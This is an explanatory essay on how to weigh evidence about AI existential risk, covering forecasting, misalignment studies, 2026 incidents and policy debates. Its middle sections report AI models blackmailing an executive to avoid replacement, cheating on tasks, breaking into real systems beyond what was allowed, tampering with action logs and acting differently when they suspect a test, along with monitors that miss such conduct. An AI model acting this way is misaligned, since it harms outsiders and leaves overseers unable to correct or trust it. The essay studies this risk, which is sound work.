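Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate the danger by the same amount. Better forecasts of test scores would mostly affect the premise that people will build advanced AI, while most of the disagreement between the tournament's superforecasters and experts was about what happens after that. Faster progress could leave less time to solve alignment, but it could also provide better tools to solve it. Ord adds that a superintelligent system might at first resemble a brilliant new graduate, and might need anything from six months to twenty years to gain the experience for senior jobs. If so, forecasters could predict AI's intelligence correctly and still misjudge how much power it would have.

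The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these results can't show whether to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%. Similarly, in the survey described by Epoch AI, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

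Waiting would not settle the question either. Suppose someone considers 3% and 0.38% equally credible estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. Extinction would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but nobody would be left to use it. If humanity survives, their confidence should shift only to 49.3% in the higher estimate and 50.7% in the lower one, because survival is very likely under both.

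Less severe events could provide evidence sooner. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether an argument about a rare disaster also predicts smaller, more common ones, and whether those happen about as often as predicted. An argument for AI risk could be tested this way if it predicted how often less capable systems would deceive their operators, resist correction or seek resources nobody had given them.

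## What today's AI systems show about future ones

Nobody can test advanced AI before someone builds it, but researchers can study the systems that exist now. Many of them see those systems as a warning. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Some present AI systems are misaligned in certain ways.
2. The causes lie in how developers train AI, so they will persist unless developers find better methods.
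3. AI will become more capable.
4. Misalignment in a more capable system does more harm and is harder to notice and correct.

The four steps imply that future systems may be dangerously misaligned, but they don't yield a probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses this reasoning to trace paths from behavior that researchers can already observe to plausible catastrophes. Few people now doubt that AI will become more capable. The disagreement is about whether present misbehavior could grow into a takeover, and whether developers will fix it in time.

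### The argument and the evidence in 2023

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), Leonard Dung distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. A chess program that loses to mediocre players may be trying to win and failing, so its losses don't show that it has the wrong goal. Dung gives two cases of misalignment. The first is the original version of ChatGPT, which claimed that 47 was larger than 64 and made racist remarks when users asked it to play a role. The second is an OpenAI agent that played a boat-racing game and earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to go around in circles and crash, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

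Dung argues that both systems were able to do better. Leaving out a racist remark is no harder than writing fluent prose, and finishing the race is easier than finding the loophole. A weaker agent might have missed the loophole and raced properly. Language models also solve more problems when users tell them to reason step by step, so they must already have had the necessary knowledge.

Dung infers from these cases that misalignment is hard to predict and to fix, that it occurs under several training methods, and that machine learning normally produces some degree of it. He also sees two reasons why advanced AI might be safer. Misaligned systems are less useful, so companies have less reason to release them, and a more capable model may learn more accurately from human feedback.

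He thinks other effects of capability are more worrying. People can't easily check a scientific paper they don't understand, so they may reward a system for being convincing instead of correct. A more capable system will also find more loopholes. And a system that understands that it is in training and what its developers want to see could behave well until they can no longer stop it. Such a system would look useful, so its developers would no longer have a commercial reason to hold it back.

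The weak point is Dung's definition of a goal, under which a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps people predict its behavior. This makes it easy to show that present systems are misaligned, since even a chatbot that invents facts can qualify. But a takeover would require a system to pursue a goal for a long time, in many situations and against resistance, and neither of his cases comes close to that.

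Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined how much of the argument researchers had confirmed by observation. She reviewed the literature, compiled a database of examples and interviewed six AI researchers, all of whom already worked on existential risk. She called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", and it varied a good deal between the parts of the argument:

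- **Exploiting a badly chosen objective.** The evidence was strong. One public list had more than 70 examples, mostly from games and simulations. A healthcare system in use in 2019 did real harm. It used patients' expected costs to judge how ill they were, and because Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, it rated them as healthier even when they had more chronic illnesses.
- **Learning a wrong goal from a correct objective.** The evidence was weak. Every example came from a demonstration and none was harmful. Researchers could see only what a system did, so they couldn't tell a wrong goal from a bad habit.
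- **Seeking power.** The evidence was weak here too. Some agents had sought power in very simple simulated worlds. Language models had expressed a wish for it, but they might have been imitating their training text. Hadshar knew of no convincing case in the real world.

She offered two explanations for the gaps. Wrong goals and power-seeking might never become serious problems, or the systems of 2023 might not have pursued goals consistently enough to show them. The evidence at the time fitted both. Developers have since built agents that work toward a goal for hours, so researchers can start to tell the two explanations apart.

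### Experiments on newer models

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The company had also adopted a new strategy that conflicted with the model's goal.

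Lynch and colleagues ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. For some models, either the planned replacement or the conflict of goals was enough by itself to lead to blackmail. When the researchers removed both, the blackmail stopped. Telling the models not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

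The comparison shows that the threat and the conflict caused the behavior. The experiment is good evidence that models from many developers were capable of choosing blackmail, but the 96% rate is poor evidence of how often they would do so under realistic conditions. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, and had put the embarrassing secret among a small number of emails, where a model could hardly miss its importance. They knew of no such behavior in real use.

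It also does not show what training had led the models to pursue. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), at OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, studied that question more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model in training gets its reward from a grader, which may be a program or another model. The grader usually rewards what users want, so a model that cares about users and one that cares only about reward will behave alike, much as the key-collecting agent looked just like the chest-opening one.

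To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Because the same model changed as training went on, this supports the claim that the training method is the cause. But the researchers tested only one run of an older model, without the safety training that developers normally add.

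In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Of these models, the one that cheated most did so almost 80 times as often as the one that cheated least. The three that cheated least are also among the world's most capable, which is evidence against a simple rule that AI cheats more as it becomes more capable.

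Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. Hadshar describes an experiment in which developers gave agents a slightly wrong objective, and the more capable agents departed further from what the developers intended, sometimes quite suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites early signs that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback they receive. More capable systems are better at exploiting a given fault, but developers can remove faults and train models not to exploit them. Gray Swan's figures combine both effects, so they are compatible with the earlier evidence. The leading companies may have put more work into prevention.

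A low measured rate of cheating can still mean many cases. A model that cheated on 0.8% of a million tasks would cheat 8,000 times. The true rate may also be higher, because testers can count only the cheating they recognize, and cheating is harder to recognize when the system is cleverer.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI models harmed outsiders during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the company's first three cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case and published a much more thorough assessment.

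All four happened in hacking exercises that an outside company had built. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests. It has studied three of the cases in depth:

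- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually kept going, so stopping may have been luck.

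Anthropic at first described these as close to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they could reach was simulated. It later revised this view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real led the model to mention possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

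Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic found milder versions of both tendencies in earlier models, but could not identify a single cause in training.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5 but gave it internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

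These incidents fill part of the gap that Hadshar found in 2023. She used Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking: an active effort to gain and maintain power in ways the designers didn't intend, because of a problem with the system's objectives. Mythos 5 acquired passwords and access that nobody had given it, and looked for money to pay for a phone number. It did so because these things were useful for its task, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts.

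But it did not try to keep what it had gained. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no concealment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did coordinate and tried to tamper with the records of their actions, but they too were still working on the tests they had been given. Nobody has yet published a real case in which an AI system pursued power for a lasting goal of its own.

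How common such behavior is depends on what one counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four, but in nearly all of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack a real system. The institute's nine in 43 is a better guide to what Mythos 5 did when it had the chance. It is still weak evidence about ordinary use, because the model had been told to hack something and its safeguards were off.

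### The comparison with ape language

Some scientists think that the conclusions of this kind of research go beyond the evidence. Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argue this in *Lessons from a Chimp* about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal that its developers would reject. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

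In one of those attempts, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and some researchers took this as the invention of a new word. She could equally have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of the signing copied what the teachers had just signed, and confidence in the whole field soon collapsed.

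Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming: it relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks a clear theory of what scheming is, and tends to describe a model's outputs in terms of what the model wants or believes. In both fields, a fairly small group of researchers expected to find something remarkable in a subject that is easy to see as human.

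The criticism applies more to some of the newer evidence than to the rest. The blackmail experiment had a control condition and many runs, so it was not an anecdote. But language models learn from a great deal of fiction, and in a story with a deadline, a threat and a secret affair, blackmail is an obvious next step. A model that was just continuing the story would produce the same result as one protecting itself. Højmark and colleagues' study is less open to this objection because it compares versions of the same model and tests a specific prediction about how training changes them.

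The real incidents are the hardest to dismiss because nobody designed them to produce misbehavior. Fifteen systems installed the malicious software, whatever was happening inside the model. It is still uncertain why the model acted as it did, and that uncertainty affects any prediction about a later system.

Anthropic was too trusting in its first explanation, which it later revised, because it had taken the model's written reasoning as a report of what the model believed. Reading too much into a model's words can therefore make the model seem not only more sinister than it is but also more innocent, which the comparison with apes leaves out.

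### When a model suspects a test

AI systems may behave better when they conclude that they are being tested, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. Tests can therefore underestimate how often the systems would misbehave in real use. In the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

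This could make a passed test nearly worthless. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test, and a misaligned one that doesn't recognize it passes 10% of the time. After the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

But if a misaligned model always recognizes the test and behaves well, it will pass every time too, and the chance remains 20%. If a misaligned model has an even chance of recognizing the test, the chance falls to about 12%. A developer who doesn't know how often models recognize its tests can't tell which of these numbers applies.

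A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated can also make it look worse. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and tried it on several models. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might do so less often if the systems were real. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings were simulated, when they were in fact real.

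According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they noticed they were being evaluated. Anthropic has some evidence that training was responsible, since adding more exercises aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. That makes it less likely that the models had just memorized the right answers, but they could still have recognized that they were being tested.

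Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell from the scores companies publish whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

One response is to watch what models do in real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which people look for hidden problems. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior from its incidents. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Monitoring also cannot show how a model would behave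 given an opportunity it has never had.

### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think this last problem is decisive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can learn from their mistakes until an AI system is able to defeat humanity, but that a mistake after that point is fatal. Every method for controlling AI therefore has to come from experience with systems too weak to take over, and has to work the first time it is used on a system strong enough to do so.

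Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers test every part on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and nobody can go and repair the probe after launch. Probes fail fairly often even though engineers understand them much better than anyone understands a neural network. They also contributed to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's understanding should be expected to cause human extinction.

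The opposite view is that AI will become safe as most technology has, through people finding and correcting faults. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* quotes Yann LeCun's 2023 prediction that customers and regulators will exert "huge pressures to get rid of unaligned AI systems". Dung's observation that misaligned systems are less useful supports this prediction, as does some of the record. Biased reasoning has become less common across Anthropic's released models. After the incidents, the company also added tests for the behavior it had missed, stricter monitoring and better isolation from the internet.

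Evan Hubinger of Anthropic accepts much of this about present systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judged most language models at the time to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. The incidents of 2026 came after he wrote this, but they don't clearly contradict him, since a model can behave well in nearly all of its work and badly in a few unusual situations.

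The two sides disagree about what future failures will look like. Step-by-step correction works if systems fail visibly while the damage is still limited, as Mythos 5 did. It never tried to hide its actions, and developers learned from the failure, though outsiders suffered some harm. Correction fails if a system understands that misbehaving now would lead to retraining and therefore waits, because the first failure anyone notices could then be irreversible.

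Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no test on a weak system can reproduce a real chance to take over, but their comparison to a space probe probably overstates the gap between tests and that situation. A probe goes from the ground to space in a few minutes, while AI systems have so far gained power over the world in many smaller steps, each of which gives developers new information. If a system can do only a little more damage than its predecessor, most of what developers learned from the predecessor should still apply. This argument is much weaker if an intelligence explosion compresses many steps into a few months.

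*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) proposes that developers first make AI follow instructions in safe situations, where it couldn't succeed in going rogue, and make sure that it isn't merely pretending. They would then study how its behavior carries over from one kind of safe situation to another, until they understood this well enough to predict what it would do in a dangerous one. The jump from safe to dangerous situations, which worries Yudkowsky and Soares, would then rest on a scientific prediction backed by evidence, though that prediction would still have to be right the first time.

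The incidents show how far researchers are from making such predictions. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was real and others that it was simulated. It has since run one, but it thinks its tests probably still have other gaps. The step-by-step view can still be right despite surprises like this, as long as they remain survivable.

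Even specialists have disagreed widely about how likely misalignment is to pose serious risks. Transformer describes an informal 2021 survey of AI safety researchers in which some put the chance below 5% and others above 95%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose him, but says it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow behavior that could contribute to a loss of control.

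### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models in use in summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026 the rating had risen to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

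Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the "low" rating on several claims. The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely. If a model were misaligned in a more limited way, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognize tests more often than it believes.

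In October METR published an outside opinion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

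The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. A reviewer with more access might have found the safeguards stronger or weaker.

The reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating, because some reasons last longer than others. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. For a catastrophe to happen, a model has to be dangerously misaligned, it has to be capable enough to cause one, and the safeguards have to fail:

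| Situation | Dangerously misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Greater capability | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Greater capability, better safeguards | 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.05% |

The risk is fifty times as high in the second row as in the first, although the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse. A long record without catastrophes wouldn't help us predict this increase, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one whatever its goals are.

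There are signs that the limit is already shifting. In early November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different part of Anthropic's report. This time METR had extensive access to private data. It again found the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research.

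To keep the total risk in the table at 0.05%, the developer has to cut the chance that its safeguards fail from 50% to 1%, even though the system is better at getting around them. Otherwise, it has to make dangerous misalignment fifty times less likely and find tests good enough to confirm it.

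## Whether uncertain knowledge is enough to justify concern

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms can split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, there would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, to persuade Enrico Fermi to keep the idea secret. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), Fermi dismissed the request because he considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

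In 2015, Ord saw AI researchers repeat an earlier dispute over what counts as "conservative." What a person considers conservative depends on whether they are more afraid of raising a false alarm or of missing a real danger.

Szilard and Fermi could test their disagreement with an experiment. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on March 3 he and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, Fermi and a French team confirmed the result the same month. Nobody has a similar experiment that would show whether advanced AI would take control.

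Szilard wanted to delay publication as a precaution, but this soon failed. By his account in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi at first agreed to the delay because most of the group wanted it. After the French team published, Fermi insisted that secrecy no longer made sense, and the head of the department sided with him. Yudkowsky and Soares write in "When Leo Szilard Saw the Future," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Fermi lost the argument about publishing, but by Szilard's account Fermi won it in 1939.

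The story shows that an expert can dismiss a real danger too quickly, but it isn't evidence that this is common, since people remember Fermi's 10% estimate only because the bomb turned out to be possible.

### The argument for acting now

The case for precautions against unaligned AI has four premises:

1. The possible loss is vast and permanent.
2. On present knowledge, its probability is not negligible.
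3. Decisive evidence may come too late to act on.
4. Some useful precautions are affordable now.

If all four are true, people should take those precautions now, even though the danger may not be real. The argument doesn't require catastrophe to be likely, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Ord also points out that the evidence on asteroids is much better than the evidence on AI, but it shows that the risk from asteroids is tiny. He puts the existential risk from AI 100,000 times higher, so even a reader who seriously doubts his argument could rank AI well above asteroids.

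Critics mostly attack the second and third premises, but the fourth needs just as much care. A precaution that doesn't work wastes money, however great the danger. The argument also supports only precautions whose cost is reasonable for the risk they remove, so it can't justify a policy until someone estimates the policy's cost and how much risk it would remove.

### Expected lives saved

The simplest version of the calculation covers only extinction and counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today:

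expected lives saved = 8.2 billion × probability of extinction × fraction of the risk removed

Suppose a measure removes one hundredth of the risk, for example from 10% to 9.9%. The last column of the table shows the most the measure could cost and still be worthwhile if society will pay $1 million to save a life. The $1 million figure is illustrative, and rich countries often use higher ones.

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Highest worthwhile cost |
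|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,200,000 | $8.2 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 820,000 | $820 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,200 | $8.2 billion |

Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that someone who put the risk at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10 might not act very differently, because either number would make AI a key global priority. The table partly supports him. The measure is worthwhile in all three rows if it costs $1 billion, in the first two if it costs $100 billion, and only at 1 in 10 if it costs $2 trillion. Both numbers call for serious attention, as Ord says, but they can lead to opposite decisions about an expensive policy.

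He also wrote that it doesn't take much evidence to move someone from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. This is correct, because the evidence only has to be 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Three or four heads in a row give about that much reason to think a coin has two heads. Moving from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 takes about as much evidence as ten heads in a row.

The first row doesn't quite represent Ord's own view, because his 1 in 10 covers more than extinction. The calculation also leaves out everyone who might live in the future. Including them would multiply every row by the same number, so the ratios between the rows would not change. But if that number were large enough, almost any measure would look worthwhile at almost any probability.

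### Tiny probabilities and the burden of proof

In their 2024 essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if the chance that God exists is tiny, because the reward would be infinite. Suppose the future could contain 10 quadrillion people. A one in a trillion chance of saving them all would then be worth as much as saving 10,000 lives. By this reasoning, anyone could demand any sacrifice by describing a big enough disaster.

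This is a good objection to arguments that depend on enormous numbers of future people, but it doesn't refute the calculation for people alive today. At a risk of one in a billion, the measure in the table would save 0.08 expected lives, so nobody would pay much for it. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares also write that a sufficiently remote possibility isn't worth thinking about, but that 10% isn't remote.

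Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that it would be very unwise to take drastic measures on so little evidence. Even a 1% risk to billions of living people would seem to justify such measures, including stopping AI development. In their view, governments must justify restrictions on freedom, and the burden of proof falls on those who predict disaster because reasonable people can reject that prediction.

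Developers expose other people to a risk that few of them have agreed to take. If reasonable people can reject the claim that advanced AI is dangerous, they can also reject the claim that it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The signatories want to put the burden of proof on developers by banning the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

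It makes more sense to set the burden of proof separately for each policy. A government owes a laboratory's staff a strong justification for closing it, but needs less justification to fund AI safety research, which restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers suggested that the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

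### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but slowly. New AI methods may appear quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and people have to reorganize their work around them. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. The gains came once owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

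They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and more research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty, but the astronomers had seven years and knew that better measurements were coming. The third premise is that researchers may not learn enough about AI in time.

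Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice dangerous behavior before a system has much power, because organizations don't trust a new system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and better AI also helps them detect deception.

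They therefore favor resilience, a society's capacity to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them. The measures they recommend, whatever AI turns out to be, include stronger defenses against cyberattacks, early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also support, more cautiously, wide access to AI, including models that anyone can download, although they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

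They oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring a license to build it. The necessary knowledge is already widespread, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one could also affect a huge number of users at once.

Resilience has the advantage that people can agree on much of it without agreeing on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks is worthwhile even if that probability is 1 in 10,000, because criminals attack them too. But resilience is of limited use against extinction or a permanent loss of control, because people can't recover from either. It helps prevent these outcomes only if it stops a smaller failure from growing.

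Events have also weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. In 2026, AI models broke into outside systems while companies were still testing them. Careful customers can't prevent failures that happen before they receive the product.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. The objection is fair, because electricity also spread slowly but never helped design a better version of itself. The paper still holds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because slowing AI down could leave the United States with weaker defenses than its adversaries' means of attack.

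### What precautions can cost

Precautions can create new dangers, as Szilard's did. He feared that Germany would obtain uranium from the Belgian Congo, so he and two colleagues asked Albert Einstein for help, and Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and the American effort that followed eventually produced the atomic bomb. A precaution against a German bomb therefore helped create nuclear weapons, which now have their own row in Ord's table.

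Restrictions on AI could also backfire by concentrating power in the few organizations that still had the best systems, or by depriving defenders of tools that attackers had obtained elsewhere. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

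Delaying advanced AI can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, or 3 million a year, and that a safety measure removes one hundredth of the extinction risk but delays these benefits by a year. The delay would then lead to 3 million deaths, while the measure would save 8.2 million expected lives if the extinction risk is 1 in 10, but only 820,000 if it is 1 in 100. Ord himself notes that AI might protect humanity from other existential risks, which would be another reason not to delay it.

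Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary". It acts on harms that people expect but have not yet seen, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs.

They developed this test mainly for misuse, where a criminal does the harm but the restriction falls on the company that made the tool. The test supports their position less well for unaligned AI. If a system causes harm by pursuing a goal its user never gave it, the company that trained it is much more directly responsible, so a rule restricting that company needs less justification than one restricting a toolmaker because of a criminal's actions.

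Focusing on extinction may also draw effort away from harms AI is already causing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, among others. They write that if AI is a normal technology, such problems are far more important than the catastrophic risks.

There is some evidence that attention does shift. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. For the next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to risks from the most capable systems and left these subjects to others, such as a United Nations panel. This division of labor may be sensible, but it works only if the others cover those subjects.

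Some precautions help with both kinds of harm. Incident reports, for example, can reveal a discriminatory hiring system as well as one that evades its operators. Other precautions help with only one. A treaty that limits the training of new models wouldn't help a person whom an existing system treats unfairly. Governments can deal with present harms before settling the dispute about extinction. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against deepfakes or misinformation.

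### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful rules if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 experts worked on the report, with a panel of advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Kapoor was a writer and Narayanan a senior adviser. The report makes no policy recommendations.

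Both sides of the dilemma are real. Some governments decided which AI models to regulate by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while answering. A threshold based on training doesn't measure this, so the rules began to go out of date within a few years.

On the other hand, evidence can also go out of date while a major law is being made, which usually takes years. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, a similar measure from METR had passed three hours.

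Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to do so, and people must use them in settings that give them the opportunity. They found that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, and that the evidence was too weak to predict how their tendencies would develop.

The third condition is different because people can control it directly. They decide whether an AI system runs a power grid or only drafts emails, whether it has access to the internet, and whether it can spend money or open accounts without permission. A government can therefore reduce the opportunity for harm before anyone knows how dangerous the systems are. Tight limits would also make AI less useful, so the dilemma remains, but as a more ordinary choice between safety and convenience.

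Governments can also seek evidence rather than wait for it. AI companies already have much of it, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private. Governments could obtain some of it through laws that require companies to report incidents and that protect employees who disclose dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself.

### What different levels of confidence would justify

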